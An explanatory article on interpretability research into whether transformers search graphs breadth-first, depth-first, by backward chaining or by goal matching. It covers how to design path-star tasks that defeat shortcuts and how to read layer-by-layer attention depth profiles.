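# Do transformers search graphs breadth-first, depth-first or by matching to the goal? How attention across layers can tell

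## The graph, the transformer and the accounts to be told apart

Graph search is the task of finding a route through a network of points. A transformer, the type of neural network behind current large language models, can sometimes answer a route question without writing down any intermediate steps. Nobody programmed a search procedure into it, so any procedure it uses came from training. Several different procedures can produce the same answer, so we can't tell from a correct answer which one the model used. Researchers therefore examine the network's internals, particularly attention, the mechanism that moves information from one word of the input to another.

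A graph consists of nodes and the edges between them. In a directed graph, each edge runs one way, from a parent to a child. A path is a sequence of nodes in which an edge leads from each node to the next. In a path-finding problem, the task is to find a path from a start node to a goal node, to find only the first step of that path, or to decide whether one exists. A tree is a graph with one root, in which every other node has exactly one parent, so a single path leads from the root to any node.

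Graph search problems can also be written in English. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Kim, He and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on graphs and then on sentences such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus". Each sentence is an edge, and a path from the starting fact to the goal is a proof. Training went much the same way in both settings.

### A tree to search by hand

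In *Position: We Need An Algorithmic Understanding of Generative AI*, Eberle, McGee and colleagues (2025) gave language models a description of a hotel with seven locations. The lobby connects to O and G, O connects to W and Q, and G connects to V and M.

```
lobby
├── O
│   ├── W
│   └── Q
└── G
    ├── V
    └── M
```

Node depth is the number of edges between the start node and a given node. If the lobby is the start, it has node depth 0, O and G have node depth 1, and the other four rooms have node depth 2. In this example, the goal is W, and each procedure takes the rooms in the order the description mentions them.

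Breadth-first search (BFS) visits all nodes at one node depth before any deeper node. It starts at the lobby, whose children O and G become the frontier, the nodes that the search has just reached and will expand next. It visits both before the rooms behind O, where it finds W, so the order is lobby, O, G, W.

Depth-first search (DFS) follows one branch to its end and then returns to try the next. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) defines it by a rule for each move. If the current node has an unvisited child, the search goes there and marks it as visited; otherwise, it steps back to the parent. The search ends at the goal, or back at the start once every branch has failed. With W as the goal, the search goes from the lobby to O to W and never visits G, because W is on the first branch it tries. With M as the goal, it takes ten moves to reach a room two edges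 from the lobby: O, W, O, Q, O, lobby, G, V, G, M.

Backward chaining starts at the goal and steps from each node to its parent until it reaches the start, here going from W to O to the lobby. It never has to choose a branch, because each room has only one parent. But a search going down from the lobby meets a fork at every level. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) treats the downward task as harder because of these forks, which require a model to first find the path from goal to root and then reverse it.

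Direct goal matching chooses the answer by comparing the goal with the candidates, without computing the intermediate nodes, so it has no visiting order. For the first step from the lobby to W, a model that does this would score O and G against W and take the better match, which might be O only because O is closer to W in the text. *Towards an Understanding of Stepwise Inference in Transformers* (2024) describes a related computation in a model that navigates synthetic graphs. The model takes the inner product (a measure of how well two vectors align) of the goal's representation with every token's embedding, and the product is highest for neighbours of the current node.

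| Procedure | Visiting order, goal W | Visiting order, goal M |
|---|---|---|
| BFS | lobby, O, G, W | lobby, O, G, W, Q, V, M |
| DFS | lobby, O, W | lobby, O, W, Q, G, V, M |
| Backward chaining | W, O, lobby | M, G, lobby |
| Direct goal matching | none | none |

For W, the only difference between BFS and DFS is a visit to G. Backward chaining and direct matching differ even less on such a small tree, because one step up from W is O, which is already the answer to the question about the first step.

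*A Survey on LLM Test-Time Compute via Search* (2025) explains that BFS and DFS are traditionally "uninformed" procedures, which means that they explore without any estimate of where the goal lies. They use the goal only to determine when to stop. Backward chaining and direct matching both need the goal from the start, so attention to the goal in early layers is consistent with either.

The visiting orders in the table also depend on the order of mention, which neither BFS nor DFS prescribes. A search that tried G before O would also be a valid DFS. *Tackling GNARLy Problems* (2025), a study of neural networks that execute graph algorithms, accepts any BFS result with correct node depths and allows many valid DFS solutions. If rooms at the same node depth may come in any order, 48 complete orders of the hotel satisfy BFS and 8 satisfy DFS. Comparing models with only one textbook order would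 therefore reject those that search correctly in a different order. Eberle and colleagues compared their models with every possible run of both procedures.

### Tokens, layers and attention

A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a series of layers, early to late. Each layer consists of an attention part and a feedforward part. One run through all the layers is a forward pass, and it produces one output token. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, write the update at token position i in layer ℓ as

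xᵢ(ℓ) = xᵢ(ℓ−1) + aᵢ(ℓ) + mᵢ(ℓ)

where a is the output of the attention part and m the output of the feedforward part. Both parts add to the vector; neither replaces it. The running sum is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel, which does no processing of its own but carries what one layer has written to all later layers.

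Only attention moves information between positions. The feedforward part reads the vector at its own position and no other, as *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) sets out. The attention part contains one or more attention heads, which work side by side. For each position i a head computes a query vector qᵢ, and for each position j a key vector kⱼ. The inner product of query and key is a score, and a function called the softmax converts the scores into attention weights:

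weight(i, j) = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ)

The sum in the denominator runs over every position m that position i may read, so the weights, which are all positive, add up to 1. If a head at the final token of the prompt gives W a score of 2, O a score of 1 and the lobby a score of 0, then ignoring all other tokens, the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head averages a vector from each of the three positions using these weights and adds a transformed version of the result to the final token's residual stream.

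Elhage and colleagues stress that which positions a head reads from is separate from what it reads there. An attention weight shows only the position. In the first layer, the residual stream at O holds little beyond O's own token, but by the tenth it may also contain the fact that O hangs from the lobby, or other information from earlier heads. Strong attention to O in a late layer is therefore weaker evidence of a "visit" to O than it seems.

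Most language models also apply causal masking, which lets a head at a given position read that position and earlier ones but not later ones, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes. In the phrase "O, which connects to W", the token O cannot read W, so a causal model has to store the edge at the later token, W. Brinkmann and colleagues confirmed this in a small transformer with a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a fact from the model's internal vectors. After the first layer, the probe recovered the whole edge from the child's position with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 1.00, but scored only 0.19 from the position of the parent, which came earlier in the text.

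Because of masking, the position of the question also matters. Eberle and colleagues used one prompt that names the goal before describing the hotel, so the tokens for every room in the description can attend to the goal. Another prompt puts the question at the end, so the goal tokens can attend to all the rooms, but the room tokens cannot attend to the goal.

The word "depth" causes confusion in this literature because theoretical papers often use it for the number of layers in a transformer, which stays the same whatever graph the prompt describes. Node depth is a property of the graph. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models in the hotel study, has 32 layers, while the hotel has node depths from 0 to 2, and one layer doesn't necessarily correspond to one level of the tree. Researchers have to test whether it does by recording how attention in each layer divides among nodes of each node depth.

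### Searching within a pass and searching in writing

Layers run one after another. If layer 3 writes at some position that O is the parent of W, other positions can read that fact in layer 4 at the earliest. A six-layer model therefore has six rounds of communication, however many rooms the hotel has. But every position updates at once within a round, so the model can do a lot of work in parallel if no part depends on the result of another.

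Under this limit, BFS can process a whole level of the tree in one round, because the rooms on a level don't depend on each other. DFS has to make its moves one at a time, because each depends on the outcome of the one before. At one move per layer, DFS would take ten layers to make the ten moves to M, while BFS takes two to reach it. Neither count includes the layers that prepare the edges.

Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms*, work out how many layers a transformer needs for various graph problems. One layer is enough to check whether a particular edge exists. Checking connectivity, meaning whether two nodes of an undirected graph are linked by a path, requires a number of layers that grows with the logarithm of the input size, though the proof that fewer are not enough relies on an unproven conjecture. A logarithmic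 number is also enough for shortest paths and for reachability in directed graphs, but the known constructions need much wider vectors. Because logarithmic growth is slow, a transformer could in theory run searches that cover far more edges than it has layers, but Sanford and colleagues point out that training may not find them.

A model that writes text between question and answer avoids this limit. Each new token joins the input of the next forward pass, so the number of sequential steps grows with the length of the text. Ma and Sojoudi prove that two layers are enough for a complete DFS when the model writes the next node at each pass, including when it backtracks. In *Closed-Loop Graph Algorithm Execution with Small Language Models* (2026), models with one to two billion parameters received the complete state of a search as text and predicted a single action, such as which newly discovered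 neighbours a BFS should add to its queue. Readers can follow the search procedure in such a transcript, but a single forward pass leaves no transcript of its internal steps, so researchers have to use attention as evidence instead.

The boundary is somewhat blurred, because writing out a path differs from writing out a search. A model that must give the path from the lobby to W writes O as its first step, so it must already have worked out that W lies behind O and not behind G. Saparov and colleagues note that, for step-by-step answers in general, the model must in the worst case do the whole search within one forward pass to avoid a wrong turn. A written DFS, by contrast, can take a wrong turn and backtrack. Eberle and colleagues warn that written reasoning can be unfaithful to the computation that produced the answer, so even a clean transcript of BFS does not prove that the model relied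 on it.

### The candidate procedures inside a transformer

In the BFS account, successive layers extend the frontier outward from the start, one level at a time, until it includes the goal. In the DFS account, the model follows one branch through several layers and turns to another only when that one fails. Both accounts rely on an assumption that Eberle and colleagues state for their own test, that a layer may correspond to one step of the search.

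In the backward-chaining account, the model works backward from the goal. It first copies the goal to the last token of the prompt, where it predicts the answer. In each following layer, a head finds the edge that leads into the current node and copies the parent to the last token. Brinkmann and colleagues describe a six-layer model that stores the edges in its first layer and then climbs up to five of them in this way.

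Path merging is a parallel procedure, unlike any of the hand-run searches above. Every node stores the nodes known to be reachable from it, and each layer joins these sets. If the set at node 1 contains node 3, and the set at node 3 contains node 5, the next layer can add node 5 to the set at node 1. The distance covered can double with each layer, so three rounds of merging can extend single edges to paths of eight edges, while a search that advances one edge per layer would need eight layers. Saparov and colleagues propose that their small transformers learned this procedure. Those models had no causal mask, so any token could attend to any other, and the result may not carry over unchanged to ordinary language models. Ma and Sojoudi prove a similar doubling for a transformer they constructed, in which k layers reach 1 + 2^(k−3) edges ahead when k is at least 3. Six layers reach nine edges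 and ten layers reach 129. Brinkmann and colleagues also use the term "path merging", but for the joining of several partial backward chains at the final token.

According to the direct-matching account, the model retrieves the goal and the candidates, compares them and picks one. There is then no search to trace, and a more distant goal requires no additional layers.

A model may also combine several of these. The one that Brinkmann and colleagues studied chains backward unless the goal is too far away, in which case it falls back on a rule of thumb about which children are leaves (nodes without children). A finding that a model "does backward chaining" may therefore hold only for near goals.

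Telling the accounts apart matters in practice because they fail in different cases. Suppose we rewrite the hotel description so that G, instead of O, is next to W in the text, but keep all the edges the same. A model that matches by closeness in the text will now send the guest to G, while one that chains backward will still find O because it uses the edges. A real procedure should carry over to new graphs in this way, but within limits. Saparov and colleagues trained one model on problems that required looking up to 12 edges ahead, and it also solved problems that required 13 or 14, but not more.

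## Choosing a task that cannot be solved without search

A model that picks whichever room is closest to W in the text still has to attend to O, G and W. A layer-by-layer plot of its attention may look like the start of a search, even though the model never followed an edge. Attention is therefore evidence of search only if the task can't be solved by anything simpler. The hotel task doesn't meet that condition, and building one that does takes several design choices.

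### Lookahead

Lookahead is how many edges ahead a model must see to choose the correct next node. Saparov and colleagues define it as

L = min(|P|, maxᵢ |Sᵢ|)

where P is the path from the start to the goal, and the Sᵢ are the paths from the start that share no other node with P. The formula takes a minimum because a model can settle the choice either by reaching the goal or by running out of wrong branches. Suppose the goal is six edges away, but the only wrong branch ends after two. The model can rule that branch out by looking two edges ahead, so the lookahead is 2, and the distance to the goal overstates the difficulty.

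For this reason, random graphs make poor tests. When Saparov and colleagues placed edges at random, the lookahead was typically 1 or 2, and larger values were exponentially rarer. A model that can search only two edges ahead would do well on such a test set, and its average score would not reveal its failures on harder problems. It is safer to generate graphs with a chosen lookahead, as they did for their main training data, and to report accuracy separately for each value.

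Because the definition counts edges forward from the start, a lookahead of 2 seems harder than it is. If the goal is two edges from the start, the correct first step is the goal's parent, which a single lookup can find. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) leaves out such graphs because an induction head could solve them. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of a token and copies its neighbour. The hotel is one of these graphs, since both of its goals, W and M, are two edges from the lobby.

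### The path-star graph

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a graph that has only one decision to make. In a path-star graph, k branches of equal length leave a central start node, and the goal is the end of one of them. Here is one with three branches of three edges:

```
     ┌── 12 ── 7 ─── 31
4 ───┼── 8 ─── 25 ── 16
     └── 19 ── 2 ─── 40
```

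The prompt lists the nine edges in random order, then gives the start, 4, and the goal, 16. The correct first step is 8. Nodes 12, 8 and 19 each have one parent and one child, and their branches are equally long, so the graph near the start doesn't show which one is correct. To choose 8, the model has to connect it with 16 through 25. The experimenter can set the lookahead directly because it equals the length of a branch. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) points out that more complicated graphs with junctions can be built from such stars.

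A model that knows only that the answer is a child of the start will be right with probability 1/k, which is 50% for two branches, 20% for five and 10% for ten. Raw accuracies are therefore not comparable across graphs. Rescaling them as

(accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

puts guessing at 0 and perfect performance at 1. An accuracy of 60% becomes 0.2 with two branches, but 0.5 with five.

The attention pattern is worth interpreting only if the model's accuracy is clearly above chance, 1/k. Xu and colleagues observed that their small transformer first learned to name any child of the start, which raised its accuracy to 1/k, and only later, if at all, learned to pick the right one. To name any child, a model has to find the start's edges, so it might attend to the shallow nodes as it would in the first step of BFS.

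Two branches are a weak test of search, even when accuracy is high, because the model can answer by elimination. It can follow one branch at random from the start and, if that branch doesn't reach the goal, answer with the other without tracing it. Xu and colleagues suggest that this is why, with two branches, attention was split about evenly both in a model that solved the task and in one that failed. With five branches, the model would have to rule out four, which is no easier than searching.

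### How training can reward copying

Training a language model usually involves teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each token of the answer given the correct earlier tokens, even if it would have written different ones. In the example above, the answer is the path 4, 8, 25, 16. To predict 25, the model is given 8, so it only needs to find the edge that begins with 8 and copy the other end. It can get 16 in the same way. Only the step from 4 to 8 requires the goal and lookahead, because three edges begin with 4.

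Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from its trainer. They trained several models on 200,000 graphs each and tested them on new graphs of the same shape. To detect copying, they inserted a randomly chosen child of the start into the answer and checked whether the model continued along that branch, even if it led away from the goal. They also trained models to write the path in reverse, from the goal to the start. These are the results for a small transformer trained from scratch on branches of four edges:

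| Branches | Chance | Correct path | Follows an inserted first step | Correct path when trained in reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 49.8% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| 5 | 20% | 19.1% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 10% | 8.1% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

The model copied almost perfectly and guessed the first step. Its success in reverse shows that it can learn to look up parents when the training data spell out each lookup.

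Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that once the model can copy the later nodes, only the first step still provides a training signal for tracing the whole branch, and getting that step right requires every lookup in the chain to be right at once. If there were ten candidate operations for each of four lookups, all but one of the 10,000 combinations would do equally badly, so the training signal would not show which changes were improvements. They tested this by training the larger GPT-2 model on the first step alone, with nothing to copy. Its accuracy was still at chance (50.2%, 18.9% and 10.4% for two, five and ten branches), so the first step is hard to learn even without interference from copying.

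This affects how to score a model and where to measure its attention. With five branches of four edges, the written path has five nodes including the start. If each node were predicted from the correct nodes before it, a model that guesses the first step and copies the rest would get 84% of the nodes right without searching. So only accuracy on the first step counts, and only attention at the position that predicts that step can show a search. At later positions, attention to the next node may just be an edge lookup.

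### Later work on the path-star task

Bachmann and Nagarajan took the failure as a warning about next-token training in general, but later work has narrowed that claim. Frydenlund (2024) first reproduced the failure in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, where none of 11 training runs succeeded for any number of branches from two to five. But a model without a causal mask learned the task in 91 to 100% of runs when it had more layers and its training batches paired the same graph with different goals.

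*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) then showed that ordinary causal models can learn it too, after fairly small changes such as hiding part of the revealed path during training, training on branches of different lengths, or letting the goal be any node on a branch. Frydenlund argues that all of these give the model easier subproblems. If the goal is sometimes only two edges away, for example, the model can learn a single lookup first and then extend it. None of the changes worked reliably as the graphs grew, and letting the goal vary succeeded in only 3 of 20 runs under conditions closer to the original experiment.

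Frydenlund also doubts that the task is about planning. In one experiment, the model had to write out the first node of every branch paired with its end before answering. It learned to recognise first nodes and ends, but not which belonged together, and only 4 of 80 runs solved the task. Listing every pair doesn't require choosing a branch, so the difficulty seems to lie in rebuilding a branch from scattered edges. This objection is fairly mild for anyone studying search procedures, since they want to observe the model following edges from one node to the next.

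Xu and colleagues report that a small transformer trained only on branches of a single length can learn to handle three edges, but not four. The shortest branches in Bachmann and Nagarajan's main experiments had four edges, so the new result conflicts less with the earlier failure than Xu and colleagues suggest.

The training objective also matters. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) compared four objectives on star graphs. On the largest, with five branches, only the model that also learned to predict the order of upcoming tokens reached perfect accuracy. *Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction* (Nolte, Kitouni and colleagues, 2024) found a similar gap on 20-by-20 mazes. A model trained to predict the next token reached 20.6% accuracy, while one trained to fill in arbitrary hidden parts of the text reached 100%. The two models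 also differed in architecture, however.

A failure on the path-star task is therefore weak evidence that transformers can't search. It mainly means that the model has no search procedure to study. To get a model that has one, it makes sense to train on graphs with different branch lengths, while keeping all branches within each graph equally long. If branches within a graph differ in length, the wrong ones may end early and reduce how far ahead the model has to look.

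### Labels, order, names and mentions

Some tasks ask whether a path to the goal exists. If every goal in the data is reachable, a model that always answers "yes" will score 100%. Saparov and colleagues used only reachable goals, which works for their task because the answer is a node, but wouldn't work for yes-or-no questions. For those, about half the goals need to be unreachable, and the model must not be able to recognise them without search. For example, if unreachable goals never appear in the edge list, the model only has to check whether the goal's name occurs there. One solution is to put two separate stars of the same size in each prompt and draw the goal from either, so that reachable and unreachable goals look alike.

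The order of the edges can also reveal the answer. If the prompt lists each branch in one piece, from the start outward, the first node on the goal's branch always appears a fixed distance before the goal in the text. In Frydenlund's 2024 study, with the question placed before the graph, the causal model succeeded in every run when only whole branches were shuffled and in none when the edges were shuffled individually. Frydenlund also proved that a model needs only a constant number of layers to look back this fixed distance, however long the branch.

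Full shuffling makes the task harder for a reason unrelated to search. Because of the causal mask, the model needs different rules depending on which of two connected edges comes first. Frydenlund's 2025 study therefore included an intermediate version where the edges of each branch stay in order but are mixed with edges from other branches. The model could learn this version. A model that solves it but fails on fully shuffled edges may be failing because of the mask.

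Node names should be random and change from graph to graph, so that a name gives no information about the node's position. The graph must also be large enough to prevent memorisation. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that a model could ignore the names and memorise where the answer is for each possible order of the edges. The hotel graph has six edges and thus 720 orders, few enough to memorise. A graph with five branches of four edges each has 20 edges and about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders. Repeating a graph with different goals, as Frydenlund did, also helps, because a model that ignores the goal will get most of the repeats wrong.

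The number of times a node appears in an edge list is an easily overlooked clue. A node appears once for every edge it belongs to, so in a five-branch star the start appears five times, each end once and every other node twice. Frydenlund found that models pick out the ends by counting these appearances. The counts don't reveal the right branch in a path-star graph, since all the candidates for the first step appear equally often, but they might in less regular graphs.

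Unequal mentions also distort the attention measurements. A head that spreads its attention evenly over the edge list would give the start five times as much as an end node, and a plot by node depth would show more attention to shallow nodes for reasons unrelated to search. Extending every branch one node past the goal's depth would give the goal and all intermediate nodes two mentions each in the edge list. The start and the goal's extra mention in the question would still need separate treatment.

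### Graphs in the prompt and graphs in the weights

All of this assumes that the model reads the graph from the prompt, but it may instead have memorised the graph in training, as a language model might have memorised a well-known metro map. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, trained transformers on the edges of a single path-star graph and on the first steps for 75% of its branches. The prompt then contained only the goal. On graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, the models predicted the first step for the remaining branches with up to 100% accuracy, although similar models fail even on tiny path-star graphs when the graph is in the prompt.

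The models seem to have managed this without searching. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that the embeddings of a branch's first node and its end had moved close together during training, even when the model had seen only individual edges. The model can then compare the goal with the start's children and pick the closest, without a chain of lookups. This is direct goal matching, and it gives correct answers on branches that the model never saw as a whole. A test for search therefore has to use a new graph, since a model can succeed on new paths through a familiar one without searching.

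### How well language models navigate graphs

CogEval (Momennejad et al., 2023) is an early source for the claim that language models can't navigate graphs. Bachmann and Nagarajan cite it for language models' failures at path-finding posed as word problems. It is now mainly of historical interest because it tested models from 2023 or earlier.

Xu and colleagues report more recent scores on star graphs. They switched off the written reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, so that it had to answer in a single forward pass. It passed on branches of up to five edges without examples and up to seven with examples in the prompt. GPT-4o and the open model Qwen3-32B reached five edges after further training on the task. The criterion was generous, since a model passed at a given length if it beat guessing for at least one of five branch numbers. Passing at seven edges therefore doesn't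 mean that GPT-5.4 solved such graphs reliably.

The limit applies to search within a forward pass. When Xu and colleagues trained models to write out the path back from the goal, they solved branches of 20 edges after only 20 training updates. The claim that language models fail at graph navigation therefore now needs qualification. Attention studies, though, are concerned with search that isn't written out, where the limit leaves a fairly narrow range of usable tasks for pretrained models, from three edges to about five or seven.

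### Checklist of controls

| Control | Shortcut it removes |
|---|---|
| Lookahead of at least 3, with accuracy reported for each value | Looking up the goal's parent; hiding failures behind easy cases |
| At least three branches of equal length | Choosing by elimination or by branch length |
| Scoring only the first step, against chance of 1/k | Copying each next node from the revealed path |
| Unreachable goals in half of all yes-or-no questions | Always answering "yes" |
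| Edges shuffled individually | Jumping back a fixed distance from the goal |
| New random names in a graph with many edges | Recalling a memorised graph or edge order |
| Several goals for the same graph | Answering without using the goal |
| Equal numbers of mentions | Identifying nodes by how often they appear |
| A new graph, given only in the prompt | Matching the goal to embeddings learned in training |

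## Working out what each account predicts, layer by layer

A plot of seven rooms across 32 layers has enough peaks and dips to fit almost any account, so writing down the predictions before looking at the data is safest. The hotel tree fails several of the controls just listed, but it is small enough to work out every prediction by hand, and Eberle and colleagues measured a pretrained model's attention on it.

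### The attention depth profile

The attention depth profile gives, for each layer, the way a token divides its attention among nodes of each node depth, with the goal counted separately. Usually the token of interest is the final token, the last one in the prompt, because the model predicts the answer from its position. For layer ℓ, let a(ℓ, t) be the final token's attention to token t, averaged over all heads in the layer. Then

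A(ℓ, d) = sum of a(ℓ, t) over all tokens t that name a node at depth d

P(ℓ, d) = A(ℓ, d) / Σₖ A(ℓ, k)

The denominator is the attention to all node tokens together, so the values of P in a layer add up to 1, however much attention goes to words like "connects". Two summary numbers follow:

mean attended depth(ℓ) = Σ d × P(ℓ, d), summed over all depths d

goal share(ℓ) = attention to tokens naming the goal / attention to all node tokens

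Suppose that in some layer the final token gives 0.04 of its attention to the lobby (all mentions added together), 0.06 to O, 0.02 to G, 0.06 to the goal W, 0.01 to Q, and 0.005 each to V and M. These add up to 0.20, and the other 0.80 goes to punctuation and ordinary words. Dividing by 0.20 gives a profile of 0.2 at depth 0, 0.4 at depth 1 and 0.4 at depth 2. The mean attended depth is 1.2, and the goal share is 0.3.

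Neither number shows which branch receives the attention. O and G make a fair comparison because they have the same node depth and the hotel description mentions each of them once. O's share of the attention the two receive, here 0.06 out of 0.08, or 0.75, is a simple branch measure. It should be 0.5 if the model prefers neither branch.

Hou, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, used an early version of the profile, also averaging the last token's attention over heads in each layer. From these averages, they used a simple classifier to predict which statements a problem required and each one's height in the reasoning tree. In a GPT-2 model trained to find, for example, the fifth-smallest of 16 numbers, the early layers attended to the five smallest and the last layers to the answer. So this kind of profile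 can be used to recover the order of steps, at least in a two-step task.

The order of averaging and dividing also matters. Suppose one head gives half its attention to node tokens, all at depth 2, while another gives them only 2%, all at depth 0. Averaging the heads first and then dividing, as above, puts 96% of the profile at depth 2. Dividing within each head and then averaging puts only 50% there. Averaging first better discounts heads that give little attention to node tokens. It still helps to report the denominator, which is the share of attention on node tokens, because a profile based on 2% of the attention means little.

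### What uniform attention already gives

As with the star graph, unequal mentions mean that even uniform attention does not produce a flat profile. In the yes-or-no prompt that Eberle and colleagues used, the question asks whether someone can get to W from the lobby, and the description of the hotel follows. The counts are:

| Room | Node depth | Mentions | Share under uniform attention |
|---|---|---|---|
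| lobby | 0 | 4 | 0.36 |
| O | 1 | 1 | 0.09 |
| G | 1 | 1 | 0.09 |
| W (goal) | 2 | 2 | 0.18 |
| Q, V, M | 2 | 1 each | 0.27 together |

If attention is spread evenly over the 11 mentions, the mean attended depth is (4 × 0 + 2 × 1 + 5 × 2) / 11 = 12/11, or about 1.09, and the goal share is 2/11, or about 0.18. A goal share of 0.18 in an early layer therefore doesn't indicate that the model is searching for the goal, even though it is twice the share of any other room except the lobby.

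These baselines hold only if the profile adds up the attention to a room's mentions. If it averages them instead, every room counts once, and the baselines become 10/7 (about 1.43) and 1/7 (about 0.14). This changes whether the invented layer above looks deep or shallow. With adding, its mean attended depth is 1.2, above the baseline of 1.09. With averaging, it is 1.29, below the baseline of 1.43. The goal share and O's share are above their baselines either way in this example.

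Even heads that have nothing to do with search don't attend uniformly. Some favour recent tokens, which in this prompt means V and M, and others always attend to the start of the text. Hou and colleagues partly corrected for this by running the same analysis on a randomly initialised model and rescaling their scores so that its result counted as 0. That removes the effects of the prompt's layout, but not attention patterns learned in training. Comparing goals can remove more of those. Eberle and colleagues ran the prompt with W, Q, V and M in turn as the goal, and all four versions have the same baselines. A head that always favours the end of the prompt should do so in every version, so whatever changes with the goal is more likely to matter for the task.

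### Predictions on the hotel tree

The table assumes for now that the final token carries out the search, that each step shows up as attention to the nodes it visits, and that no other heads add noise. It lists O's share only for steps that attend to O or G.

| Account | Rooms attended to, step by step | Mean attended depth | Goal share | O's share against G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFS | lobby; O and G; W, Q, V and M | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 0, 0.25 | 0.5 |
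| DFS, G first | lobby; G; V; M; O; W | 0, 1, 2, 2, 1, 2 | 0 until the last step, then 1 | 0, later 1 |
| DFS, O first | lobby; O; W | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Backward chaining | W; O; lobby | 2, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Direct goal matching | W, perhaps with O and G | between 1 and 2 | high early | 0.5 |
| Path merging | nothing in particular, then perhaps W | near baseline, then perhaps 2 | near baseline, then perhaps high | 0.5 |

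BFS treats the goal like any other room until the search reaches it. At the third step, W is one of four rooms at its depth, so its share is 0.25 if rooms are weighted equally, or 0.4 if mentions are. A goal share close to 1 would have to come from a later step, after the model had identified W as the goal.

The row for DFS with G first lists only new rooms. A search that also attends to rooms it passes again while backtracking would go lobby, G, V, G, M, G, lobby, O, W, with depths 0, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 0, 1, 2. In both versions, the depth falls at least once before the search finds W, whereas in BFS it never falls. But a DFS that tries O first, and W before Q, has the same mean depths as BFS. It differs from BFS because it does not attend to G at the second step and attends only to W at the third, where BFS attends to all four rooms at that depth.

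Backward chaining involves no choice between branches, but it does require detecting when to stop. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* gives recognising the root as one reason the root-to-goal task is harder, since a model that writes out its steps has to reverse direction there.

The 2, 1, 0 pattern also depends on where the model stores the edges. In the causal model Brinkmann and colleagues studied, the edge from a parent to a child is stored at the child's token. To find W's parent, a head attends to W and brings back O. The next head attends to O and brings back the lobby, so no head needs to attend to the lobby. If a model stores the hotel's edges this way, the final token would attend first to W in the question, then to W in the description, then to O, and the depths would be 2, 2, 1. Storing edges this way doesn't add a step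 to a forward search, because the tokens that store the lobby as their parent are O and G, the rooms the search reaches next. If the final token doesn't attend to the lobby at the end, that is therefore weak evidence against backward chaining.

Direct matching predicts that W is important from the start and that O gets no more attention than G while the model compares them. O may get more attention later if the model has to name the first room on the route. Once the model has picked O, by whatever method, a head may attend to it just to copy it into the answer. The yes-or-no prompt avoids this because its answer isn't a room, but a head that attends by closeness in the text would still favour O.

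Path merging happens at the tokens that name the rooms. Saparov and colleagues note that each node can store either the nodes it can reach or the nodes that can reach it. The hotel description mentions every room after its parent, so under a causal mask only the second is possible. In one layer, O's token can attend to the lobby while W's token attends to O. In the next layer, W's token attends to O again and also gets the lobby. W's token then contains the whole path, and the final token only has to attend to it once to answer "yes". In earlier layers, the final token's attention may show nothing of interest.

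### Which observations separate the accounts

Changing the goal distinguishes forward search from the other accounts. BFS and DFS explore without regard to where the goal lies, so their attention should be the same for goals W and M until the search finds one of them. Backward chaining starts from the goal, so its second step reaches O when the goal is W and G when the goal is M. If attention in the middle layers switches from O to G when the goal changes from W to M, plain forward search can't explain it unless the search has already finished by those layers.

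Early attention to the goal fits both backward chaining and direct matching, so we have to tell them apart by which nodes the model attends to next. In backward chaining, it must attend to the goal's parent and then to that node's parent, while direct matching requires neither. The hotel is a poor test of this difference because the only room between W and the lobby is O, which is also a candidate for the first step. The three-branch star from the previous section is a better test. Its branches are 4 → 12 → 7 → 31, 4 → 8 → 25 → 16 and 4 → 19 → 2 → 40.

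With start 4 and goal 16, backward chaining visits 16, 25, 8 and 4. Matching compares 16 with 12, 8 and 19, and does not use the nodes at depth 2. Node 25 matters most because it is neither the goal nor a possible answer. The prompt mentions 7, 25 and 2 twice each, so under uniform attention 25 should get a third of their combined share. A much larger fraction, in layers after the attention to 16, would favour backward chaining. Counting the extra mention of the start and the goal in the question, uniform attention over this prompt gives a mean depth of 1.5 and a goal share of 0.1.

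BFS and DFS are harder to tell apart in practice than in the table, because researchers usually average attention over many prompts. Suppose a model runs DFS and tries O first in half of the prompts and G first in the other half. At the second step, its average attention is split evenly between O and G, as BFS predicts, even though no single prompt shows this split. Average attention at the third step would also be spread over both branches. To detect DFS, researchers have to examine O's share of attention in each prompt. A share close to 0 or 1 suggests that the model searches one branch at a time, while a share close to 0.5 suggests that it searches both at once.

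BFS can also look like backward chaining. After it finds W, it still has to identify the first step that led there, and one way is to trace the path back from W. The whole sequence would then be 0, 1, 2, 1, 0, and someone who saw only the later layers would mistake it for a backward search.

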